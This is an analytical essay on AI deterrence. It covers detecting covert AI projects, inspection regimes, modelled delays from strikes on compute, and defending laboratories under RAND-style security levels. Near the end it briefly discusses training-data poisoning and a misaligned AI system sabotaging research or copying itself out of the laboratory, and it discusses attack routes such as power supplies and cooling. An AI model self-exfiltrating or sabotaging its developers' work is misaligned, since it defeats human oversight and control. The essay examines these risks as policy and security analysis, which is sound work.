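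Whether 1.5 million chips would be enough for a covert project depends partly on whether open projects continue. The same group's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would take 36 times as long. Rodriguez and Cox, who assume that open projects continue, conclude that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. But if deterrence had persuaded every government to hold back, a slow secret project would have no competitor and might succeed if it stayed hidden for long enough.

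The delay would still give the other side more time to look. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the whole arrangement depends on rivals being able to detect and stop a project within its breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Better monitoring helps, and so does a longer breakout time. The paper suggests states could lengthen it by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

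Without such measures, hiding will probably get easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips made five years later could match 100,000 H100s on about 12 MW, close to the size at which Clymer's program began to miss sites. Better algorithms also make hiding easier. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that occupies 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

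A cheat could also spread one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting traffic, but thinks a competent adversary might disguise it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, claims that its methods together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That paper is about a pause backed by an international agreement, so a rival relying on its own resources could not count on the same result.

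People may be harder to hide than chips. Few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests watching suppliers too, since a data centre contains many specialised parts besides its chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, including some meant to find covert projects. These sources don't provide a single probability of detection to put into the model. A secret project at the scale of today's frontier runs a serious risk of exposure, but that risk falls each year as chips and algorithms improve.

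### What the building doesn't show

Developers used to publish much of what a foreign intelligence service would now like to know. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which show how a model's abilities depend on computing power, data and design. The article recommends that companies return to that practice and report how far they have automated their own research. But a company can publish selectively, and a rival government would have to decide whether to believe it.

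In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest argument that all this leaves MAIM without a sound basis. He says its supporters rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres. New algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and they produce no heat or construction traffic. His example of a missed signal is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using. Arnold quotes a report in the Cipher Brief, a security publication, that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations were surprised. The Washington Times (2025) reported much the same from Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence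 officials.

The DeepSeek example shows that counting chips can lead a government to underestimate its rival. It is weaker evidence that the rival's progress was impossible to see. According to the Cipher Brief, American intelligence had apparently not gone beyond initial research on the company, so the failure was partly a lack of effort. DeepSeek had also caught up with American models but had not surpassed them. And the leading power was watching the lagging one, whereas MAIM depends mainly on the lagging power watching the leader.

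Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI development more easily than the United States can spy on China's. Security at American laboratories is lax, and an open society gives foreign agents more room to work. Chinese AI companies have close ties to a government that keeps its citizens under heavy surveillance. But leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models for anyone to examine, which gives the United States one advantage. If the balance of secrecy favours China, the leading power is more exposed to its rival's spies. That exposure helps deter the United States from racing ahead, but it would do little to deter China from doing the same.

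Arnold's other two cases are hypothetical. In one, American agencies learn too late that China has adopted a powerful new architecture. In the other, they see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. The second case is another example of the purpose problem. With more satellites, the Americans would count the chips more accurately but still not know what they were for.

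He adds that progress may come in sudden bursts, faster than a government can collect and interpret evidence. It may also happen in many places, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some of them across several sites, and there are others in allied countries. A state that expects sabotage may spread false information to make its programme look backward. An agent who copies research notes to find out how far a rival has got also brings home the research, so the rival may not be able to tell monitoring from theft.

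Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such difficulties come with any race to superintelligence and are not specific to MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened governments towards early or mistaken attacks even if no one had heard of the theory, and that the proposed talks and inspections would at least help. This is a reasonable defence of the recommendation, but it doesn't support the prediction that deterrence will arise by default, because a leading power that thinks its rival cannot see what it is doing has little reason to be deterred.

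The routine spying that Hendrycks and Khoja count on may not be enough for this job. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but will also spread noise and disinformation, making human agents more important. Yet AI may also help counterintelligence services predict where foreign officers will try to meet these agents. A source inside a leading laboratory could settle questions that satellite images cannot, but would be hard to find and keep.

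### Where to draw a red line

The hidden evidence matters most for the red line that Hendrycks and his colleagues prefer, fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. A well-placed employee would certainly know that AI research had been automated, at least once the automation was complete.

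MIRI, which thinks that automated research leaves too little time to react, considers moving the line back to the abilities that would make automated research possible, but finds several difficulties. A model trained to be the best available programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. And a model can improve a good deal after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A government watching from abroad faces all the same uncertainty as the developer, and also can't be sure its sources are right.

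Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. Laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct restrain people in the same way. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack when "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, arrives would be too vague to influence anyone. They would start with an ambiguous line and have governments clarify it through continuing talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from a small act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

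Delaney's example of NATO and Russian jets supports the same point, but NATO tracks the jet on radar, just as a government knows when its power grid has failed. In both cases, only the threshold for a response is vague. With AI research, the lagging power may not know whether the event has occurred. A vague threshold makes it harder for the leading power to safely approach the limit, but it cannot make up for the lagging power's lack of information about what the leading power is doing.

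*Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would supply the missing information. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line that sabotage is meant to punish. MIRI sees a way out only if the state threatens other targets, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. That would look like blackmail, which governments have good reasons to resist.

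A less drastic option may be to treat refusing an inspection as crossing the line, since a state can see that its rival has refused even if it cannot see what lies behind the refusal. Hendrycks and Khoja hint at this when they say that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions if it rejected demands for transparency and hardened its projects despite repeated escalation. This line would be easy to monitor, but it would produce many false alarms, because innocent states also refuse inspections to protect military secrets or valuable commercial research.

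MIRI prefers a line much earlier in the process, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Disputes would then be about evidence that governments can actually collect, but some of AI's benefits would be delayed. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines, provided that inspection makes them enforceable. Agreeing on one would be difficult because the AI industry already depends on the clusters that MIRI would want to restrict. To stay well below such a line today, a government would have to give up a great deal long before anyone could show that it was racing.

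### Inspection and exposure

Inspectors could answer many of the questions that satellites and spies leave open. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras monitor the hardware, and instruments outside the chips measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors can rerun some of the owner's declared work to check that it gives the declared result. If they still have doubts, the owner switches the chips off and the inspectors verify that the chips stay off. The equipment need not be expensive. Rodriguez and Cox report that the hardware would initially cost less than ten billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

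Governments have a more serious reason to refuse monitoring, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to do better by agreeing to limit their weapons. To trust such an agreement, each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure of compliance, but the same information can help it plan an attack. An inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where they are and how well the other side protects them. If a state would have to reveal so much that it became unsafe, it will refuse, even if it fully intends to comply. Arms control is possible only when some level of monitoring reveals enough about compliance without exposing too much. Coe and Vaynman find this obstacle in the contest over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between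 the world wars and in the Cold War.

Inspections of an AI data centre can also reveal how to attack it. Inspectors who check how much electricity a site uses may learn which substation supplies it, and those who examine the cooling system may learn how to disable that system. The leading power would reject such inspections if it wanted to remain free to act as it chose. It might reject them even if it meant to hold back, because it could not be sure that its rival would attack only with cause.

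Coe and Vaynman treat exposure to attack as a drawback of monitoring, but deterrence under MAIM requires projects that rivals can both see and sabotage. Some exposure is therefore part of the arrangement, as long as it is mutual and neither side's nuclear forces become easier to attack. A large data centre is also hard to hide, so letting an inspector visit one gives away less than revealing where a missile submarine is on patrol.

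Commercial secrets are a separate obstacle. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *total research transparency would be nice* that complete openness would force companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on third-party audits.

AI could make such audits less intrusive. Inspectors might load an AI system onto a computer inside the data centre, let it read the developer's code and records, and allow it to report only whether the work was permitted. Both sides would then watch the computer being erased. The AI Futures Project lists privacy-preserving AI audits and lie detectors for interviews among the technologies it most wants to speed up. Such an audit could show that a site is not running automated research, while hiding from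 the rival how the developer's models work and how to disable the site's cooling.

But each side would have to trust the auditing system. Neither government is likely to accept a system built by the other, because it might hide a violation or leak secrets, and even a jointly built system could contain a flaw that only one side knew about. Arnold objects that deterrence shouldn't rely on tools that may not exist until AI has passed the critical thresholds. Simple versions could be tested first in ordinary commercial data centres, where a mistake would do less harm.

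An AI auditor also cannot inspect a building that nobody has declared. The two sides would need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, including military ones, where an inspector might see things far more sensitive than AI chips. Barnett points out that refusing to open such sites would cause trouble even if they contained no AI programme, because the other side could not verify that.

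## How much sabotage would slow an AI project

A lagging power that detects a race still has to act against it. In the payoff model, a successful attack had a permanent effect, but most real sabotage would only delay the project by weeks, months or years. Whether the threat of sabotage can restrain the leading power depends on how long the delay lasts and what each side can do during it.

### Cyber sabotage and kinetic strikes

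The rungs of the escalation ladder differ in how long they might delay a project, how often a saboteur could use them, and how visible they are.

| | Likely delay | Repeatability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyber sabotage | Unknown; longest if the developer doesn't notice | Until the developer finds the weakness | Low; it may look like an ordinary failure |
| Overt cyberattack | Probably short, unless it breaks equipment | Poor, since each attack exposes a weakness | The damage is obvious, but the culprit may not be |
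| Kinetic strike | Months or more at one site; up to a few years for a national effort if the strikes are very large | Possible for as long as the attacker accepts a war | Unmistakable |

Cyberattacks often work only once, because each attack gives the defender a chance to find and repair the flaw it exploited. After a few serious incidents, AI companies would probably disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks and vet their staff more carefully. Cyberattacks, the cheapest form of sabotage, could therefore become harder just when the lagging power most wanted to stop the project.

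Secrecy also weakens the deterrent. If developers blame a failed training run on their own mistakes, the saboteur gains time without provoking anyone, but the leading power learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A saboteur who wants to deter has to let the victim know that the failures were deliberate, unless they become so frequent that the project looks hopeless.

A kinetic strike leaves no such doubt. Its effects are also easier to estimate, because analysts can count chips and forecast how fast a country will replace them.

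### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far the United States and China could set each other back by destroying compute. It starts from a milestone, such as superintelligence, and the "effective compute" a developer would need to reach it. Effective compute combines the hardware with the quality of the software that runs on it. If a better algorithm trains an equally capable model with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

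Three sets of estimates supply the numbers:

- **Total compute.** A published forecast gives the growth of the world's stock of AI chips.
- **National shares.** Epoch's data show how much each country has and how it is spread over sites. Those data are thin for China, so the author uses other estimates that give it about 14% of the world total. The share falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.
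- **Software progress.** A model by the AI Futures Project predicts how quickly algorithms improve, given the compute available for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Destroying chips therefore slows the software too.

The author then removes some of a country's compute, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches the milestone.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Result |
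|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Supply chain alone | Advanced chip production | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Existing compute and chip production | A similar peak, which falls off more slowly as superintelligence approaches |
| Sustained attack | 90% of existing compute, then 90% of each month's new compute, as well as chip production | The longest delay |

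Overall, the author estimates that sabotage would delay an AI project by roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of at most three years.

### Why the damage washes out

Losing nine-tenths of its compute could set a country back by only months, because AI hardware is growing so fast that most of the compute a developer will eventually use doesn't exist yet. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of compute and its stock doubles every year. A strike destroys 90 units but leaves chip production intact. A year later the country has 110 units instead of 200, and after three years it has 710 instead of 800. It reaches 200 units about six months late, but 800 units less than two months late.

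The country also loses the research it would have done in the meantime, which appears in the strike model as slower software progress. Even so, a single strike on data centres hardly delays superintelligence in the model.

Attacking chip production reduces future compute instead. If the factories in this example stopped for two years, the stock would stay at 100 units during that time and reach every later level two years late. The attack becomes less useful as the project advances, because closing the factories won't delay a developer that has already installed the chips it needs.

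This makes it hard for the lagging power to decide when to attack. An early attack does the most damage and requires hitting the fewest targets, but a government would be risking war over a forecast, because AI systems would still be unimpressive and nobody could prove that superintelligence was near. By the time models are powerful enough to be evidence of that, most of the hardware will be running, and the attacker will have to strike the data centres directly.

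Damage to a country's chip factories matters for longer if its existing chips are destroyed too, because the country then depends more on the chips those factories would have made.

A sustained attack slows a project more because the factories make few new chips and the attacker destroys most of those that reach a data centre. Each further loss also slows the project more than the last, since developers give up their least useful experiments first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute needs six times as long, which supports this. By that estimate, if an attacker could hold a developer to a tenth of its compute, a final stretch of six months would take three years. But the attacker would have to keep striking a nuclear-armed state throughout, and would find it much harder to negotiate an end to the conflict.

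### Recovery by centralising compute

Several companies normally share a country's AI compute, and each uses much of its share to serve customers. A government under attack could redirect this compute. In one version of the strike model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of everything built later, to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of even the combined strike on data centres and chip production. After a strike on the supply chain alone, the leading developer can end up better off than if nobody had attacked.

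A government could offset even a large strike on its country's compute by giving the leading developer most of what survives. Suppose, as the author does, that before the attack the developer has 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses 37% of them to serve customers. That leaves 12.6 units for research. If a strike destroys 80 units across the country, the government can still give the developer 18 of the remaining 20 for research, over 40% more than before. At that 90% share, the strike would have to destroy about 86% of the country's compute to leave the developer's research worse off.

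The calculation overstates how well the defender would fare. Chips that belong to different companies and sit in different places are hard to combine into one system, and the rest of the economy would lose the AI services it had come to rely on. But a limited strike could still backfire. In the author's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens the US government into nationalising compute, which leaves the leading American laboratory with more of it than it would otherwise have had.

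A government that has already centralised its compute can't recover from a strike by redirecting compute from elsewhere, which may make China more vulnerable than the United States. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to matching American ones. That would leave China with less compute to redirect than the United States, where it is spread among competing companies.

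### The heavier burden on China

Even on a conservative count, a strike on compute would involve several dozen sites, some with more than one building to destroy. China would have to hit considerably more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces are much less able to operate far from home.

China also depends on Nvidia chips, both legal and smuggled. An attack on the supply chain that serves American developers would therefore hold back China's own build-up, and if the United States retaliated with a similar attack, China could end up further behind than before. The analysis that presents the strike model calls a pre-emptive Chinese strike "almost infeasible".

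This is a serious problem for MAIM as its supporters usually describe it, because the lagging power has to make the threat. The United States could more plausibly cripple a Chinese project with kinetic strikes, but it has less need to while it is ahead.

### Would developers rebuild?

All these estimates of delay assume that the attacked country keeps spending as planned. The author doubts that private investors would, because they and their insurers are wary of billion-dollar projects that could be attacked, but thinks a government might pay instead if AI had become important enough for a rival to attack.

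The war in the Gulf provides some evidence on this. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that one can fail without stopping the others. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and local banks, payment firms and a ride-sharing service reported disruption.

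Recovery seemed to go well at first. Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that repairs in the Emirates were progressing and that the disruption had stayed local and limited. Amazon advised customers to move their work to one of its dozens of regions in other parts of the world.

The buildings have taken much longer to restore. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the data centres in both countries were still offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that repairs were continuing without a completion date. It also reported that cruise missiles had since hit the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media claimed was "destroyed". *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data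 beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

So a small attack can close a data centre for more than six months, at least while the war continues. How much this delays an AI project depends on whether the developer has spare capacity elsewhere. If it does, it could resume work there, much as Amazon's customers did. A developer that relied on a single enormous cluster could not, even if it had stored copies of its trained model in other places, because it would still lack the chips to continue.

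The war may also have discouraged investment. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but Tom's Hardware reports that nobody had signed a lease well over a year after the announcement. The war may not be the only reason. Companies that avoid the Gulf can build in safer countries, so their caution is weak evidence of what would happen if someone attacked data centres in the United States. Washington would have far more reason than a Gulf state to pay for rebuilding, especially if it believed it was close to winning the AI race.

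### How far could software make up the loss?

The other assumption, fast software progress, is harder to test. At the slow end of Barnett's range (a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed), a developer left with a tenth of its compute would need about two years to make up the loss through better software alone. At the fast end (sixtyfold), it would need about seven months.

An attack would probably slow progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the main uncertainty is by how much. If new algorithms depend on large experiments, destroying compute holds back both hardware and software, and the delay could be longer than the one in the model. But if AI systems can find improvements with few experiments, even a sustained attack may not delay the project much.

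A cruder comparison gives a similar answer. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. By that estimate, destroying 90% of a developer's compute and preventing the developer from replacing it would delay the project by about one to two years.

Some older forecasts predicted much longer delays from a war. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes a scenario in which China invades Taiwan quickly and without bloodshed, and other countries respond only with trade sanctions. Even then, Taiwan's chip factories would lose the foreign materials, spare parts and software they run on. China would need years to replace them, which could delay transformative AI to 2043 or beyond. The strike model also includes the loss of these factories, but its delays are far shorter. The difference depends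 mostly on how much a developer still needs when the attack comes. Losing the factories matters much more if AI that can transform the economy requires decades of chip production than if a few more years of software progress on existing chips would be enough.

The trends that make projects easier to hide also limit how long any threat to hardware can remain effective. *Against racing to AGI* argues that developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres. Destroying a small number of buildings could then no longer stop developers.

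### The record against nuclear programmes

States have sabotaged nuclear programmes several times, and how the targets responded matters as much as the delay. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished Iraqi reactor. Iraq never rebuilt it, but put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the scale of that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

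Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's enrichment program range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. After security researchers exposed the worm, its makers could not expect to use it the same way again.

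The air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. They destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and badly damaged the other two, according to Liberal.gr's *Ιράν*, a Greek news report. Israel and the United States attacked again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. Later that year Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, well over a year earlier. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* notes that Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, had reached the same conclusion.

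Inspectors have been unable to verify what Iran has done with its enriched uranium since the strikes. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and European powers reimposed UN sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). Just before the second war, the agency could not say where the uranium was or whether Iran had stopped enriching. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored such material, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

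The second war did not restore inspectors' access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November 2026 that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site, and that the fate of the stockpile remained uncertain. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack again. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* adds that the IAEA doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected.

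The strikes therefore delayed the programme, but the attackers lost much of their knowledge of it. President Trump said the second war was needed to stop an Iranian bomb, although neither the inspectors nor American intelligence had seen any rebuilding. A leading power whose data centres had been attacked would have the same reason as Iran to hide its work. In the payoff model's terms, one successful attack could reduce the chance of detecting the next race.

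The nuclear record probably makes sabotage look more effective than it would be against a leading AI power. Iran could not stop Israel and the United States from striking again, and it had much less money for rebuilding than the American government would have. The compute needed for an AI model of a given ability also falls each year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, so an AI developer can get closer to its goal even if it rebuilds nothing.

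### What a delay is worth

Kinetic strikes on compute seem able to delay superintelligence, but they would prevent it only if the attacker were willing and able to continue them indefinitely. A delay may still be very valuable to the lagging power. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, and in the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. If either figure is right, a one-year delay that affected only the United States would put China ahead. But an attack on the chip supply would slow China too, and an American counterstrike could erase the rest of China's gain.

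The lagging power might instead use the time to negotiate inspections, or both sides might use it to learn how to control a superintelligence. The strike model's author thinks an attack would spoil these opportunities. It would convince the leading power that its rival was a threat, making the leading power less likely to treat that rival generously if it won. Developers would probably move into hardened sites under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. The leading power might accept inspections under threat, but it would have a strong incentive to cheat.

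Suppose that sabotage in the payoff model gains only three years, and that the 60 points the lagging power assigns to the status quo represent 20 years of independence, or 3 points a year. A three-year delay is then worth 9 points. With a 70% chance that the attack works, the expected gain is 6.3 points, far less than the 20 points the lagging power loses by attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if the lagging power sees at least a 38% chance that a successful attack will lead to something permanent, such as an agreement that both sides can verify.

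By a similar calculation, the leading power races if sabotage can only postpone its success, because racing is then worth 68 points (100 minus 32 in expected damage) and holding back is worth 60. It would be deterred only if it saw at least a 36% chance that a successful attack would end the race for good. That threshold would be lower if it feared that China might overtake it during the delay.

A large enough attack could therefore pass Delaney's six-month test for sabotage and still fail to deter a government that expected to win in the end.

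Deterrence may still be possible lower on the escalation ladder. The strike model covers only physical attacks on compute. Its author suggests that cyberattacks might be enough to stop governments from automating AI research, or that fear of economic collapse might restrain them. How well either would work is unknown.

A delay may be most valuable to a nuclear-armed state with no AI industry. It could threaten both the American and Chinese projects without having data centres of its own to lose, and use the extra time to bargain with both governments before either had a superintelligence.

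## Whether the leading power could defend its projects

Sabotage deters only while it has a good chance of working, and the leading power can lower that chance. In the payoff model, the lagging power no longer gains by attacking once its chance of success falls from the baseline 70% to below one third. The leading power could therefore remove the incentive to attack with defences that stopped a little over half of the attacks that would now succeed, provided it finished them before the lagging power decided to act.

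### Information security

RAND (2024) studied how AI developers could protect a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers a developer at each level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
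| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
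| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that they would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the bottom two security levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

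Two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what SL5 would require. Contributors included security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Much of the work can't be hurried, because developers need specially shielded buildings and chips with security features that manufacturers take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues hope that developers who do this slow work early could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

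Even if that timetable holds, SL5 might arrive no earlier than the AI it is meant to protect. The authors' main use case is a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research, which is where Hendrycks and his colleagues would draw their red line. The authors cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

Companies are unlikely to be able to defend their AI projects alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A company also can't run its own counterintelligence service against foreign spies. But if the government stepped in to help, a rival might well conclude that Washington had taken over the race to build advanced AI.

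SL5 would also leave some kinds of sabotage possible. RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, and its study did not address how to keep a model intact or how to keep it running. Thiergart and colleagues include both aims, but a laboratory can still lose its electricity even if its weights are perfectly guarded. Strict isolation might even help a saboteur who only wants to cause delay, because at SL5 RAND would have developers put security before availability. For example, engineers would be forbidden to connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault.

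SL5 would not hide everything from spies either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain the techniques behind a model. Unlike weights, these techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A rival that could no longer steal the model might still learn how much progress its developer had made.

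### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI lowers the cost of searching for weaknesses. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a new way to break codes. A small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars, and although most would be worthless, an attacker needs only one that works.

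A defender can run the same kind of search and repair the flaws it finds. The leading power should have an advantage because it has the better AI and knows its own systems. RAND's SL5 measures already include a continuing search for unknown flaws. If defenders find software flaws faster than attackers do, cyber sabotage could become much harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that the number of usable methods will eventually fall to zero.

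A defender who finds a flaw can't always fix it quickly. A weakness in the chips may last until the next generation of hardware, and better software doesn't protect an exposed substation or stop an employee from taking bribes.

Training data is particularly hard to protect because developers take in enormous amounts of it from outside, and a saboteur can tamper with it before it reaches them. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all such data in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it. But in March 2026 they judged the best available defences insufficient against a sophisticated attacker, and said that only research breakthroughs could fully solve the problem.

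This uncertainty could help a lagging power even if it had tampered with nothing. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. If the developer could not disprove the claim, the armed forces might hesitate to use the model in weapons or military planning, and a decisive advantage would have to come from those uses.

Automated research also creates a risk from the AI systems themselves, which gain the access human staff have as they take over a laboratory's work. A compromised or misaligned system could use that access to sabotage the research or copy itself out of the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat but leave specific measures against it for a later version.

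A leading power with better AI may therefore gain an advantage in finding and fixing software flaws. But it could not count on that AI to protect the whole project, which may remain vulnerable to corrupted data, insiders and attacks on its electricity supply.

### Bunkers and dispersed sites

A bunker could protect chips from conventional missiles. But even if a developer managed to bury a large data centre, it would still need electricity and a way to release heat. An attacker that could not reach the chips could attack the power lines and cooling equipment instead. The owner could bury generators and build spare cooling outlets, but each addition would make the site more expensive and slower to build.

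Only a much more violent attack could overcome good protection of this kind. Delaney thinks a few high-altitude nuclear detonations would set AI development back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept them all. A lagging power would have to be desperate to launch such an attack, so a bunker could weaken the threat even if a nuclear-armed rival could still disable the bunker.

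The larger obstacle is time. Earlier estimates put the American lead over China at two to six months, much less time than it would take to design and build a large underground complex. The leading power could build bunkers while it raced, but the construction would compete with its ordinary data centres for engineers, generators and money.

Dispersal protects a project by giving the attacker more targets, none of them essential. Running a finished model at many sites is fairly easy, since each site can have its own copy. Training one model across many sites is harder, because the sites work on different parts of the data and must keep sending one another large amounts of information to combine their results.

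SL5 security could prevent this. Under the draft standard, every computer with direct access to the weights sits inside a "weight enclave", a closed-off part of the network within a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need a very long time to copy the model. People have to carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make distributed training infeasible. They mention that sites could exchange updates by courier once a day, but call the idea speculative. They have also asked other experts whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a hostile state.

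The leading power may therefore have to choose which attacks to guard against while it trains a model. A single closed site is safer from hackers but easier to target with missiles, while a network of sites is harder to bomb but has more staff and connections to protect. This conflict is less severe once training ends, because couriers could take the finished model to several enclaves, each running thousands of automated researchers. Dispersal could thus protect this later stage of a race better than the training run, although every copy of the model would also need guarding.

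### Missile defence

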